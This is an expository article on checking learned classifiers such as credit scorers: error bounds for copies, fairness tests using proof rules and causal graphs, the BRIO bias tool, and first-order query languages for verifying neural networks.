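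In the table, r and s are the rates in two groups, and a and b are the groups' shares.

| Rule | Largest difference | Example at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| "If", and "not" in the target | ε | 0.01 |
| "Or" in the target, building or recovering a part | 2ε | 0.02 |
| "And", building | 2ε | 0.02 |
| "And", recovering a part | 2ε/g | 0.40 for g = 0.05 |
| "Or" in the condition list | ε + ε × \|r − s\| / (a + b) | 0.17 for r = 0.9, s = 0.1, a + b = 0.05 |
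| "Not" in the condition list | (2 + a)ε / (1 − a) | 0.14 for a = 0.80 |

The tolerances in the last three rows are large only when the group is small. For example, if "married or divorced" covers 55% of applicants, and the two approval rates are 0.64 and 0.40, the "or" rule adds less than half of ε to the tolerance.

Errors can add up when answers are multiplied, so a product of ten answers can in principle be off by as much as 10ε. If ten conditional answers are each 0.90 in the original and 0.95 in the copy, the products are 0.35 and 0.60, a difference of 0.25 at a tolerance of 0.05. Adding the probabilities of several values of one variable is less risky, because the probabilities of all its values sum to 1. For example, "moderate or worse" covers three of the five degrees of hepatitis, but its error cannot exceed 2ε because it is the same size as the error on the other two degrees, "absent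 or minor".

These are worst cases, and independent errors would partly cancel out. But a copy's errors may well all have the same sign, for example if the new training set contains more sick patients than the old one.

### Rare events and odds

The same amplification occurs in ordinary probabilistic models. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, studied belief networks, which represent a probability distribution by many small tables of conditional probabilities. In their fire alarm network, when people are reported to be leaving the building and there is no smoke, the probability that someone has tampered with the alarm is 0.50. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises this conditional probability to 0.65. A copy of the network with the higher prior would therefore pass a check of the prior at ε = 0.05, since the priors differ by only 0.016,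 but its conditional probability of tampering would differ from the original's by 0.15.

Chan and Darwiche prove that the effect has a limit if one measures the change in *odds*, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The prior odds of tampering nearly double, from about 1:49 to about 1:27, and so do the odds in the final answer, from 1:1 to about 13:7. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2014), another version of the paper, gives a bound for this change of 0.616 on the logarithm of the odds, a factor of about 1.85, which applies to every conditional probability in the network. Chan and Darwiche warn that measuring changes by their absolute size "can be very misleading".

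A copy usually differs from its original in many probabilities at once. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) uses a distance that covers this case. Each full combination of values has a ratio, the copy's probability divided by the original's. The distance d is the logarithm of the largest ratio minus the logarithm of the smallest. The odds of any query, conditional or not, can differ between the two systems by a factor of at most eᵈ. If every ratio is between 0.91 and 1.10, this factor is at most about 1.21, and no query's probability can differ by more than 0.05.

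That is a very strong requirement because it applies equally to the rarest combinations. If the original gives a positive probability to one combination in a million and the copy gives it 0, the distance is infinite. A checker who can only sample outputs could hardly establish such a bound for a system with many variables.

### What a check of simple queries leaves open

Suppose each of ten yes/no symptoms has probability 0.50 in the original and 0.55 in the copy, so every simple query passes at ε = 0.05. If the symptoms are independent in both systems, the probability of at least six symptoms is 0.38 in the original and 0.50 in the copy, a difference of almost 0.13. With a hundred such symptoms, the probability of at least 53 is about 0.31 in the original and 0.69 in the copy. Independence therefore guarantees that an *exact* match carries over to the combined queries, but it does not guarantee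 this for a match within a tolerance.

Statisticians call the largest difference over all such events the *total variation distance*. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) gives the standard formula, half the sum of the absolute differences over all full combinations of values. If this distance is at most ε, the copy is within ε on every query that an analyst can build in the target with "and", "or" and "not". It is therefore a better measure of a copy than the largest difference on the simple queries.

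Total variation distance cannot be calculated from the simple queries. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (2026) notes that it does not break down variable by variable, even when the variables are independent. Efficient algorithms can approximate it in that case and some others, but they start from an explicit description of both distributions, which a checker with black-box access does not have.

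A small total variation distance gives a weaker guarantee for conditional queries. The answers to a query about a group with share g can still differ by up to ε/g, half the earlier bound. Leland and Choi also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in this distance while the ratio of their probabilities for some event is arbitrarily large. For example, a copy could give a rare drug reaction a probability of 0.0001 where the original gives 0.01, and the difference would add little to the distance.

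Matching every query is rarely practical. Ten variables with five values each require only 40 plain answers per condition list, since the fifth value follows from the other four, but a full table of their combinations contains almost 9.8 million independent numbers. The checker therefore has to decide in advance which complex queries matter, and either test those directly or work out how precise the plain answers must be.

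Direct testing usually needs far fewer applicants when a group is rare. Suppose women make up 5% of the applicants, and the bank wants to check their approval rate to within 0.05. If it calculates the rate by division, the bound 2ε/g, with g = 0.05, requires the premises to hold to within ε = 0.00125. When a system outputs only decisions, an equivalence test at that tolerance needs at least 82,000 applicants to confirm even the 5% share of women. If the approval rate is around 0.60, testing it directly takes about 260 women. The bank would need to draw about 5,200 applicants at random to find them, or far fewer if it can select women from its records.

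## Checking fairness by asking whether an added fact changes the answer

A faithful copy reproduces any discrimination in the original, so to find it the bank has to compare the system's answers with one another, for example its answers for men and women who are otherwise alike. In two short papers in 2025, Ceragioli and Primiero extended TNDPQ to do this by treating fairness as a question of whether a proof rule is valid.

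### Weakening as a test

The rule is *weakening*, which adds a fact to the condition list and keeps the probability:

σ ▷ t : βₚ ⟹ σ, a : α ▷ t : βₚ

Suppose a system gives a loan probability of 0.60 for applicants who are 27, married or divorced, and not white. If the probability is still 0.60 after the analyst adds "female", gender makes no difference to the answer for this group. The original TNDPQ has no rule for adding a fact while keeping the same probability. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* sets out when this step is legitimate.

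With two genders in the data, one such check per group is enough. The overall rate is a weighted average of the women's rate and the men's, so if the women's rate equals the overall rate, the men's does too. For an attribute with more values, the analyst has to check all but one of them.

Ceragioli and Primiero call a system *individually fair* with respect to an attribute if it gives the same output for cases that differ only in that attribute. They use this as a substitute for *fairness through unawareness*, which requires that the system not explicitly use the attribute. Verifying unawareness requires reading the program, whereas individual fairness concerns inputs and outputs.

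### Two attributes that look fair separately

The substitute has a weakness, which Ceragioli and Primiero demonstrate with a training set of 680 cases that all fit the same condition list. They leave the two protected attributes abstract, but gender and marital status will do:

| | Married | Unmarried | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90/100 = 0.90 | 180/240 = 0.75 | 270/340 ≈ 0.79 |
| Men | 180/240 = 0.75 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 270/340 ≈ 0.79 |
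| All | 270/340 ≈ 0.79 | 270/340 ≈ 0.79 | 540/680 ≈ 0.79 |

A system that learns these rates gives the same probability, 0.79, for women, men, married people and unmarried people, so weakening is valid for either attribute alone. But adding "female" and "married" together raises the probability to 0.90, and adding "female" and "unmarried" lowers it to 0.75. Ceragioli and Primiero conclude that individual fairness for each of two attributes does not guarantee fairness for the pair, which is the problem of *intersectionality*. A supplier can therefore make a system look fair by choosing which attributes to test, which Kearns and colleagues called fairness gerrymandering in 2018.

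However, the example works only because each query leaves the other attribute open. A married woman and a married man differ only in gender, and the system gives them 0.90 and 0.75. On fully specified cases it is therefore not individually fair at all. If it were, fairness would carry over to the pair, because the analyst could change one attribute at a time:

married woman = married man = unmarried man

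The same argument works for any number of attributes, but the analyst must include the intermediate cases, here married men, even if the bank's records contain none. Differences within a tolerance add up, as they do in a chain of copies, so three attributes that each pass at ε = 0.05 allow a gap of up to 0.15 between people who differ in all three.

Intersectionality should not be a problem for a checker who can run a scorer with a column for each attribute, because she can use it to answer the fully specified queries. It is a greater danger when she has only group approval rates, or when the system leaves out an attribute that is correlated with its inputs.

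Whether group rates are equal also depends on who applies. Suppose a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men who apply at the new branch are married. The same system then approves 78% of the women and 87% of the men, although its answer for each kind of applicant has not changed.

### Using causes to decide when weakening is valid

Weakening is valid exactly when the added fact and the target variable are independent given the condition list. Ceragioli and Primiero point out that an analyst who doesn't know how the facts are related can establish this only by brute force. For a scorer with ten yes/no columns, checking one attribute takes 512 pairs of queries if every condition list fixes the other nine columns, and 19,683 if the lists may leave any of those nine open.

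They propose using a *causal graph* instead, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means "directly causes". No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction, and each intermediate variable on it has one of three positions:

| Position of B | Example | A and C, if B is unknown | A and C, if B is known |
|---|---|---|---|
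| Chain: A → B → C | age → income → loan | dependent | independent |
| Fork: A ← B → C | marital status ← age → income | dependent | independent |
| Collider: A → B ← C | marriage → home ← savings | independent | dependent |

(The table treats each three-variable graph as complete.)

Colliders are the least intuitive case. Suppose half of all applicants are married and half have savings, independently of each other, and that applicants own a home if and only if they are married or have savings. Savers get a loan with probability 0.80 and others with probability 0.40, so married and unmarried applicants both have a probability of 0.60. Adding "owns a home" to the condition list makes marital status informative, because unmarried homeowners all have savings and so have a probability of 0.80, while married homeowners still have a probability of 0.60.

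TNDPQ's new *causal labels* put the arrows on the left side of a judgement, next to the facts. Ceragioli and Primiero then allow weakening with an attribute under two conditions:

- Neither the attribute nor the target variable is a direct cause of the other.
- The condition list blocks every path between them. It blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider, or if it omits some collider together with all of that collider's effects.

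One of their examples has four arrows: age → marital status, age → income, age → loan and income → loan. Suppose the analyst wants to add marital status to a list that contains age 27 and income 40,000. There is no direct arrow between marital status and the loan, so the first condition holds. Two paths connect them:

marital status ← age → loan

marital status ← age → income → loan

Age is a fork on both paths and is in the list, so it blocks them. If the system gives the loan probability 0.60 for this list, the analyst may add "married" and keep 0.60. If the list contained only the income, the first path would remain open, and marital status would then be evidence of age, which affects the loan.

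The rule covers intersectionality as it stands, because the list may already contain a protected attribute such as gender. It also avoids the problem in the 680 cases. If gender and marital status both affect the answer, the graph has an arrow from each to the loan, and the first condition rules out weakening for either, even though the group rates happen to be equal. A numerically correct step can therefore fail the conditions, so failing them does not prove that a system is unfair.

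### Does the classifier respect the graph?

A graph of the world describes how age, income and repayment influence one another, but it does not show how a particular classifier uses its inputs. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) acknowledges that the classifier does not use the graph to calculate its answer.

The fairness test has a serious gap, because a proof can certify an unfair system as fair. Suppose loan officers used to favour married applicants, and the bank trains a scorer on their decisions. Once age and income are known, marital status may have no effect on repayment, so a graph of repayment has no arrow between the two. Weakening then derives 0.60 for the married applicant, but the scorer itself could return 0.70.

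A proof about the scorer needs a graph that describes the scorer. If the scorer has a column for marital status and uses it, there is a direct arrow from marital status to the answer, and weakening is not allowed. If it has no such column, every path from marital status to the answer must pass through one of its columns. A complete condition list contains all of these columns, so it blocks every path and weakening is always valid, but the analyst only needs to know which columns the scorer uses to conclude this.

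The graph is more useful as a standard for judging the system's answers than as a proof. Ceragioli and Primiero want it to help separate good correlations from spurious ones that come from biased training data. An analyst can derive an answer from the graph of the world and then query the system for the same case. If she derives 0.60 and the system returns 0.70, marital status is influencing the answer in a way that the graph does not justify. If the graph omits a real cause, however, she may blame the system for a legitimate difference.

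### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Individual fairness keeps everything except the protected attribute fixed, which can be unrealistic. A man with an income of €65,000 might have earned less if he had been a woman, because gender affects job opportunities. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires the system to give the same output for a person and for the person they would have been with a different value of the protected attribute.

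The usual method starts from a causal graph. The analyst gives the protected variable a new value, deletes all arrows that lead into it, and holds fixed the other variables that have no causes in the graph. She then recalculates everything that depends on them. Ceragioli and Primiero change this method because a classifier's inputs may include too few of these root variables. They drop the protected variable's effects from the condition list and keep every other fact.

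In their example, a married man has an SAT score of 1100, a PhD, five years of experience and an income of 65,000. The classifier gives him a loan probability of 0.60. To ask what would have happened if he had been divorced, they keep his gender, SAT score and degree. They drop his income and experience, which depend on marital status in their graph. The shorter query is

Gender : m, Marital status : divorced, SAT : 1100, Degree : PhD ▷ Loan : yes₀.₆₀

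A proof then shows that this query is the correct counterfactual. One rule attaches a label for the intervention, here "set marital status to divorced". Three *cut* rules remove the items that belong in the counterfactual case: the value the intervention sets, the arrows that do not lead into the protected variable, and the original facts that are not effects of that variable. If nothing remains, the query is correct. The analyst then compares the two probabilities, exactly or within a tolerance. Both are 0.60 here, so the classifier passes.

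This method is flawed because it compares a full description with a shorter one. Suppose the analyst sets the man's marital status to "married", which it already is. The rules still drop his income and experience, so the query now covers all married men with a PhD and an SAT score of 1100. If their average probability is 0.50, the method gives him a lower chance of a loan than he actually has, even though nothing about him has changed. A lower-than-average income could also hide a penalty for divorce, by reducing his actual probability as much as the penalty reduces the counterfactual one.

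A simple remedy is to compare married and divorced men with the same SAT score and degree, leaving income and experience unspecified in both queries. This measures the difference between two groups, not what would have happened to one man if his marital status had been different. The standard method can answer the question about one man because it also holds hidden factors fixed, such as whatever made his income unusual for someone like him. But it needs equations for how income arises, which a credit scorer does not contain.

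The verdict also depends on the graph. If the analyst thinks that gender affects income, she drops income when she changes gender. Otherwise she keeps it, and if no other fact depends on gender, the test is the same as individual fairness. Two analysts who disagree about whether gender affects income can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same scorer.

### What BRIO compares

BRIO, the Milan group's bias-detection software, needs no causal graph. LUCI Lab's *Algorithmic Bias* describes it as based on TPTND. Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues (2023) explain in *BRIOxAlkemy* that the user uploads a table of cases with the system's outputs, selects a sensitive attribute such as age, and chooses between two comparisons. One compares the system's outputs for each group with an ideal distribution that the user supplies, and the other compares the groups with each other. BRIO does not check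 whether the predictions were correct. It estimates group differences from the uploaded sample, whereas some methods compute them exactly from the model.

For an ideal distribution P and an observed distribution Q, BRIO uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

and rescales it to 1 − e⁻ᴰ, so that it lies between 0 and 1. If the ideal approval rate is 0.60 and the observed rate is 0.50, the result is about 0.029. To compare groups, the user can choose the total variation distance, which for a yes/no output is the difference between the two rates. The alternative is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far both distributions are from their average. With three or more groups, BRIO compares every pair and reports the largest, smallest or average difference.

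BRIO reports a possible violation if the difference exceeds a threshold. Users can set the threshold or let the software choose a value between 0.005 and 0.05, with stricter values for larger samples and for attributes with more groups. The printed formula for this value multiplies the two counts, which makes sense only if they are first scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a step that Coraglia and colleagues do not describe. The result also depends on the choice of distance. Approval rates of 0.48 and 0.72 have a total variation distance of 0.24 but a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.04, which could fall below the threshold.

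The software can also repeat the comparison within subgroups, for example between men and women with the same repayment record. This is a brute-force version of weakening, because it fixes some facts and checks whether adding gender changes the frequency. In the standard workflow, users run the subgroup check only after the main comparison finds a difference, to see whether other features explain it. A user who followed this order would miss the bias in the 680 cases, where the overall difference is 0 but women and men differ by 0.15 in each marital group. The software also allows the subgroup check after a pass, and Coraglia and colleagues use it this way to look for biases that cancel out overall.

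BRIO can report possible violations in small subgroups even when the system is fair, although by default it skips subgroups with fewer than 30 cases. In a subgroup of 15 men and 15 women, all with a true approval probability of 0.60, the approval rates of men and women can differ only in steps of 1/15, or about 0.067. A single step is too large for even the loosest automatic threshold on total variation distance, so BRIO reports a possible violation unless equal numbers of men and women are approved. That happens about 15% of the time, so BRIO would report a possible violation the other 85% of the time. TPTND's trust rule has the opposite weakness.

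### Results on credit data

Coraglia and colleagues tried BRIO on default predictions for credit-card holders in Taiwan. They trained a random forest with 200 decision trees, a weaker forest with ten, and a single tree with two levels. For sex, the total variation distances were 0.0138, 0.0158 and 0.0278, respectively. All three models passed at the "low" setting, but the single tree would have failed at the "high" setting, whose threshold never exceeds 0.0275.

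The study's text says the single tree has the smallest distance and concludes that more powerful models tend to produce more bias, but the printed numbers show the reverse. Either the numbers are in the wrong order or the conclusion is wrong, so this experiment is not good evidence about bias in powerful models.

The later paper *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (Coraglia, Genco and colleagues, 2024) used the German Credit Dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 loan cases. Its model distinguished good from bad payers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.8, which means it had an 80% chance of ranking a random good payer above a random bad one. By then BRIO also had a risk module, which gives each sensitive attribute a *hazard value*. For every comparison that exceeds its threshold, the module multiplies the share of people affected by the cube root of the threshold, the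 cube root of the excess, and a weight for the type of fairness. The hazard value is the sum of these products.

The study compared the model's predictions with the actual defaults in the dataset:

| | Actual defaults | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.00165 | 0.00226 | +37% |
| Age | 0.00617 | 0.00946 | +53% |
| Nationality | 0.01054 | 0.00720 | −32% |
| Overall risk | 0.00566 | 0.00584 | +3% |

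Coraglia and colleagues conclude that the model is generally fair, because it adds almost nothing to the unfairness already in the data. But the overall figure is an average in which an improvement for nationality offsets a deterioration for age and gender, and better treatment of foreign workers does not help older or younger applicants. The cube roots also shrink the differences, since an excess eight times as large only doubles the hazard.

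The nationality result is uncertain because BRIO issued a warning that some of the groups it needed were empty. The study fixed six financial features, such as credit history and savings, to see whether they explained the differences. Even if each feature had only two values, fixing all six would divide the 1,000 applicants into 64 subgroups averaging about 16 people, well below the default minimum of 30.

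The hazard values have no natural scale, and Coraglia and colleagues accept that the overall risk is fully meaningful only in comparison with other models, datasets or cut-off scores. When they varied the score an applicant needs for a loan, a cut-off of around 620, instead of the original 550, gave a good balance between estimated profit and fairness risk.

### The MIRAI toolbox

Primiero (2025) later presented BRIO, in a talk of the same name, as a product of MIRAI, a company in Milan. The announcement names him as the company's co-founder and chief research officer. By then, BRIO returned all the features and combinations of features that violate a given target distribution. This should catch the bias in the 680 cases if the user specifies a suitable target. A Python library with both types of comparison is available from PyPI.

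In their paper on copies, Ceragioli and Primiero announced a module for the MIRAI toolbox that would check whether a copy preserves trustworthiness. The announcement of Primiero's talk describes only bias and risk assessment, and there is no public sign that the company has released the module. A bank could do part of this check itself by entering M1's approval rates as BRIO's ideal distribution and uploading M3's decisions. That would compare the two systems' approval rates for each group, but would not distinguish between the four relations or combine queries.

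## First-order query languages for classifiers and neural networks

A TNDPQ query concerns one condition list, and BRIO compares a few groups. A bank may also want to ask about all possible applicants, for example whether a higher income would lower the score for any of them. It might find such an applicant by luck using single queries, but no number of these queries can prove that none exists, because there are infinitely many possible incomes.

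In first-order logic, the question is

∃a ∃i ∃j (i < j ∧ F(a, j) < F(a, i))

F is the function the scorer computes, i and j are two incomes, and a stands for everything else in the application. The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and", so the formula is true if some applicant would get a lower score with a higher income. An analyst can also use "or", "not", ∀ ("for every") and → ("if … then", as in textbook logic rather than TNDPQ). The logic is *first-order* because the variables after ∃ and ∀ stand for single numbers, not for sets of applicants.

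Take a tiny scorer whose only input is income, in units of €10,000:

F(i) = 0.2 + 0.1 × ReLU(i) − 0.15 × ReLU(i − 6)

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The score rises to 0.80 at €60,000, then falls to 0.70 at €80,000. This pair of incomes proves that the answer is yes.

In *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, a paper for a 2026 invited talk, Grohe remarks that "querying is the database version of model checking". In model checking, a program tests whether an abstract model M of a system satisfies a formula P, written M ⊨ P in traditional verification. In a database, the stored data replace M and the query replaces P. Grohe wants learned systems to be as flexible to query as databases, so that analysts can write the question they need instead of choosing from a fixed list of tests.

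### The black-box language

*Query Languages for Neural Networks*, a 2025 conference paper by Grohe, Standke and colleagues, compares two such languages. Formulas of the black-box language, FO(R, F), can contain real numbers, addition, multiplication, the sign < and the network's function F, but cannot refer to the network's internal structure. In its linear version, FO(R_lin, F), an analyst can multiply a variable only by a fixed rational number, so 3i − 2j is allowed but i × j is not.

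Many familiar checks fit the linear version. If gender is a column with the values 0 and 1, then

∀a (|F(a, 0) − F(a, 1)| ≤ ε)

means that changing the gender never changes the score by more than ε. This is individual fairness within a tolerance, for all applicants in a single query. But a ranges over all real numbers, including an age of −5 and 2.7 children, so the analyst should add a condition that limits each attribute to realistic values. Otherwise a fair scorer could fail because of an applicant who cannot exist.

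Another example is the *counterfactual explanation*, the smallest change to an application that would get it approved. For a refused applicant a and a distance d, Grohe and colleagues write

F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀y (F(y) > 0.9 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a))

which should pick out the nearest application x with a score above 0.9. As printed, the query has no answer for anyone whose score is 0.9 or less. The output of the networks they study never jumps, so from any x with a score above 0.9 one can move slightly closer to a and still be above 0.9. Replacing > with ≥ solves the problem.

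"Black-box" describes what a formula can mention, not the access needed to check it. A checker who sees only inputs and outputs can refute a "for every" statement by finding a counterexample, but can never confirm the statement. To evaluate such a query, the checker derives a formula for the function from the network's weights and substitutes it for F. Tarski's decision method for the real numbers, published in 1951, then determines whether the resulting statement is true.

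### The white-box language

The white-box language, FO(SUM), treats the network as a graph whose nodes are *neurons* and whose connections have weights. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the results and its own constant, the *bias*, and then applies ReLU. The output neuron does not apply ReLU. The tiny scorer has two hidden neurons between its input and output. Both have an incoming weight of 1. Their biases are 0 and −6, and their outgoing weights are 0.1 and −0.15, respectively.

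Variables in this language range over neurons, of which there are finitely many, and not over real numbers. An analyst can compare weights, calculate with them and add them up over a set of neurons. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the query "Is the score for this income above 0.5?" is

b(out) + Σ_{x : E(in, x)} w(x, out) × ReLU(w(in, x) × val + b(x)) > 0.5

Here val is the income, b is a bias and w is a weight. E(in, x) means that the input connects to neuron x, and the sum runs over every such x. For €80,000 the left side is 0.2 + 0.1 × 8 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.70, so the answer is yes.

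FO(SUM) is close to the core of SQL, the standard language for databases. A bank could store the neurons in one table and the connections in another, then query for neurons it could remove without changing a score by more than ε. In the tiny scorer, the neuron with bias −6 doesn't affect the score of an applicant who earns €50,000, but removing it would raise the score at €80,000 from 0.70 to 1.00.

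### What analysts can express in each language

Two networks with different weights and layers can compute the same function. A query is *model agnostic* if it has the same answer for any two such networks. Every black-box query is model agnostic because it uses only the function. A white-box query may or may not be model agnostic.

| Query | Black-box | White-box, known depth | White-box, any depth |
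|---|---|---|---|
| Is this applicant's score above 0.5? | yes | yes | no |
| Does a higher income ever lower the score? | yes | yes | no |
| Is the average score over a range of incomes exactly 0.50? | no | yes | no |
| Are there more than a million neurons in the first hidden layer? | no | yes | yes |

The third row may be surprising, since the black-box language has all the real numbers available. Grohe and colleagues prove that no formula in that language can test whether a function's integral from 0 to 1 is zero, even if the function is continuous and piecewise linear. Their proof uses a function with narrow triangular teeth of equal size, some pointing up and some down. Its integral is zero exactly when as many teeth point up as down, and first-order logic over the real numbers cannot compare the sizes of two finite sets. Adding 0.50 to the function shows that no formula can test whether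 an average is 0.50 either.

In the white-box language, an analyst who knows the network's depth can calculate the integral by adding the areas under the pieces. She can also calculate *Shap scores*, which measure how much each input contributed to an answer, if she assumes the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed.

The white-box language is almost useless for questions about a network's function if the network's depth is unknown. Grohe and colleagues prove that a model-agnostic formula that has to work at every depth gives the same answer for all networks, so it cannot express even "Is F(0) equal to 0?" This is because a white-box formula can describe only how neurons are connected within a limited number of steps, but one can stretch a connection into a long chain of neurons with weight 1 without changing the function.

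The main result of the 2025 paper is that, when the number of inputs and the depth are fixed, every linear black-box query with a yes/no answer has a white-box query that gives the same answer for every such network. The layers can have any number of neurons, but the hidden neurons must use ReLU and the output must be a plain weighted sum. Grohe and colleagues paraphrase this as "SQL can verify neural networks". They leave open whether the result extends to queries that multiply variables or to networks with other activation functions.

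Many credit scorers do not meet the condition on outputs, because their last step converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. This does not affect the question about income, since the curve always rises and therefore preserves the order of scores. To check a tolerance, the analyst can compare the sums. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so if two systems' sums differ by at most 0.20, their probabilities differ by at most 0.05. This test can be too strict when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Sums of 5 and 6 fail it, although their probabilities, 0.993 and 0.998, differ by much less than 0.05.

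### How the proof works

The difficult step is replacing variables that range over infinitely many numbers with variables that range over neurons. Grohe and colleagues do this by dividing the space of possible values into finitely many *cells*.

For the tiny scorer, the query about income concerns pairs of incomes (i, j), which are points in a plane. The scorer's function F has breakpoints at 0 and 6, where a ReLU term switches on, and is linear between and beyond them. The proof cuts the plane along the lines i = 0, i = 6, j = 0, j = 6 and i = j, and along the lines where F(i) = F(j). Each condition in the query is either true everywhere or false everywhere within a cell, so testing one point per cell is enough. For example, in the cell where 6 < i < j, the higher income always gives the lower score.

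The proof then handles the quantifiers from the inside out, treating "for every" as "there is no exception". The cells lie in stacks, each above an interval of i. For "there is a j", the proof keeps every interval whose stack contains a suitable cell. For "there is an i", it checks whether any interval is left.

The breakpoints are the inputs at which hidden neurons switch. A hidden neuron with bias b and incoming weight w switches at −b/w, which is 6/1 = 6 for the second neuron. A few neurons are therefore enough to name a cell, so a formula that ranges over neurons can range over cells. With more inputs, the cells are flat-sided regions in a higher-dimensional space. The proof calculates the pieces of the function layer by layer, using one step of the formula for each layer, so the depth must be fixed.

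### The cost of an answer

Evaluating a fixed FO(SUM) query takes time polynomial in the size of the network. Grohe gives a stronger result, that the task is in TC⁰, a class of problems that computers can solve largely in parallel. But the white-box version of a simple black-box query is likely to be very complex, and Grohe and colleagues say that the method's usefulness in practice remains to be investigated.

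Evaluating black-box queries directly has a similar problem, because the computation required involves a doubly exponential function of the number of quantified variables, q. For a scorer with ten inputs, the question about income has eleven such variables, nine for the other attributes and two for the incomes. If the function were 2^(2^q), its value at q = 11 would have over 600 digits. Queries with only "for every" quantifiers in front of linear conditions are easier to handle, and practical verification tools concentrate on them.

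Even a query with one variable can be hard to answer when the network is deep. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) prove in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one input and one output ever returns anything but zero. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of search problems with no known fast general method. Earlier hardness proofs let the number of inputs grow. In this one, the binary digits of the single input encode a list of true/false choices, and the network is built to test whether these choices satisfy a given logical formula.

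This result corrects a remark in the 2025 paper, which describes black-box queries on ReLU networks as computable in polynomial time in principle, because a network translates directly into a formula. If this held for networks of any depth, the NP-hard problem could be solved in polynomial time. But the formula can be exponentially longer than the network. Two neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so 20 layers of two neurons each can produce a function with 2²⁰ straight pieces, more than a million.

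The 2026 paper adds recursion to FO(SUM) to handle networks of unknown depth. A recursive rule defines each neuron's value from the values of the neurons before it, so the same formula evaluates a network of any depth. Unrestricted recursion can produce enormous numbers. For example, a rule that starts from 2 and squares the previous value at every step reaches 2^1024 after ten steps. Grohe and colleagues therefore define a *scalar* version that forbids multiplying two recursively defined values, and prove that its queries take polynomial time.

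The scalar language can express every model-agnostic query answerable in polynomial time, provided that the weights do not become too large once equivalent neurons are merged. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, it cannot express the query of whether a network ever returns a non-zero value. Grohe lists two open questions, whether this limit can be proved without assuming P ≠ NP and whether any language expresses exactly the model-agnostic queries answerable in polynomial time.

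### Comparing a network with its reference

Let G be the reference, for example the original network M1, and let R(x) mean that all of x's attributes lie within realistic limits. The statement that the learned network never differs from the reference by more than ε is then

∀x (R(x) → |F(x) − G(x)| ≤ ε)

This is a linear query. The languages of Grohe and colleagues are for one network, but the analyst can combine the two networks into one with shared inputs and with F and G as its two outputs. At ε = 0 the query tests whether the two networks are equivalent, which is hard in general. In the 2026 paper, Grohe and colleagues credit Wurm with an earlier proof that the test is hard for networks with any number of inputs and outputs.

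The limits in R are essential. Suppose G is the tiny scorer with −0.14 in place of −0.15. The two scores agree up to €60,000 and then move apart by 0.01 for every further €10,000, so the difference exceeds 0.05 above €110,000. Without an upper limit on income, G fails. Most pairs of ReLU networks would fail in the same way, because their outermost pieces are straight lines that rarely have the same slope.

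A positive answer covers every applicant within the limits, so it is stronger than any result from a sample. It also applies to groups, because a group's approval probability is an average over its members. If the systems never differ by more than ε on an individual, they cannot differ by more than ε on a group with the same members.

The analyst learns much less from a negative answer. In the example, the answer is "no" whether one applicant in 10,000 earns more than €110,000 or one in three does. A bank that would accept a mismatch for 1% of applicants cannot tell from this answer whether the copy is good enough. With one input, the bank can lower the income limit until the copy passes and then count the applicants above the limit in its records. With ten inputs, the mismatches may lie in many oddly shaped regions, and the bank needs the probability that a random applicant falls into one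 of them. The formula lacks information about how common each kind of applicant is, which the D in Wing's D, M ⊨ P provides.

### Kawamoto's logic of classifiers

Kawamoto's earlier proposal, *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019), included probability from the start. He aimed to express accuracy, robustness and fairness in one logic, and knew of no earlier work that used logical formulas for the statistical properties of learned systems.

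His starting point is *epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge. In it, a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation, or "possible world", that she cannot rule out. In Kawamoto's version each world is a probability distribution over cases, which one can think of as a possible test set. Let ψ mean that the classifier labels a case "will repay", and let h mean that this label is correct according to a reference, such as a human judge. The main properties are then short formulas, where I is a range of acceptable probabilities:

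| Property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P_I(ψ ↔ h) | The share of cases on which classifier and reference agree is in I |
| Precision | ψ ⊃ P_I h | Among cases labelled "will repay", the share of correct labels is in I |
| Recall | h ⊃ P_I ψ | Among true repayers, the share labelled "will repay" is in I |
| Robustness | K_ε(h ⊃ P_I ψ) | Recall is in I for every test set within distance ε of the actual one |

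Suppose 60 of 100 applicants would repay, and the classifier gives the label to 54 of them and to 16 of the other 40. Its recall is 54/60, or 0.90, and its precision is 54/70, or about 0.77. Its accuracy is 0.78, because it also correctly withholds the label from 24 applicants. If I runs from 0.85 to 1, only recall meets the standard.

The sign K_ε stands for knowledge, in the sense that the statement after it remains true under any change to the test data within the limit ε. The formula for robustness is K_ε in front of the formula for recall. Kawamoto points out that putting the same sign in front of the formula for precision or accuracy gives kinds of robustness that he had not found in the literature. The notation also makes some relationships easy to prove. For instance, a robust classifier has acceptable recall on the actual test set, because that set is at distance 0 from itself.

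*Group fairness* means that the output distributions for two groups have a total variation distance of at most ε. Kawamoto expresses this with a second knowledge operator, which covers the worlds whose outputs differ from the actual ones by more than ε. If the actual cases are all women, group fairness means that none of these worlds consists of the men in the same dataset. *Equal opportunity*, which requires the same recall in both groups, has a similar formula with h added. The logic is not suited to fairness through unawareness.

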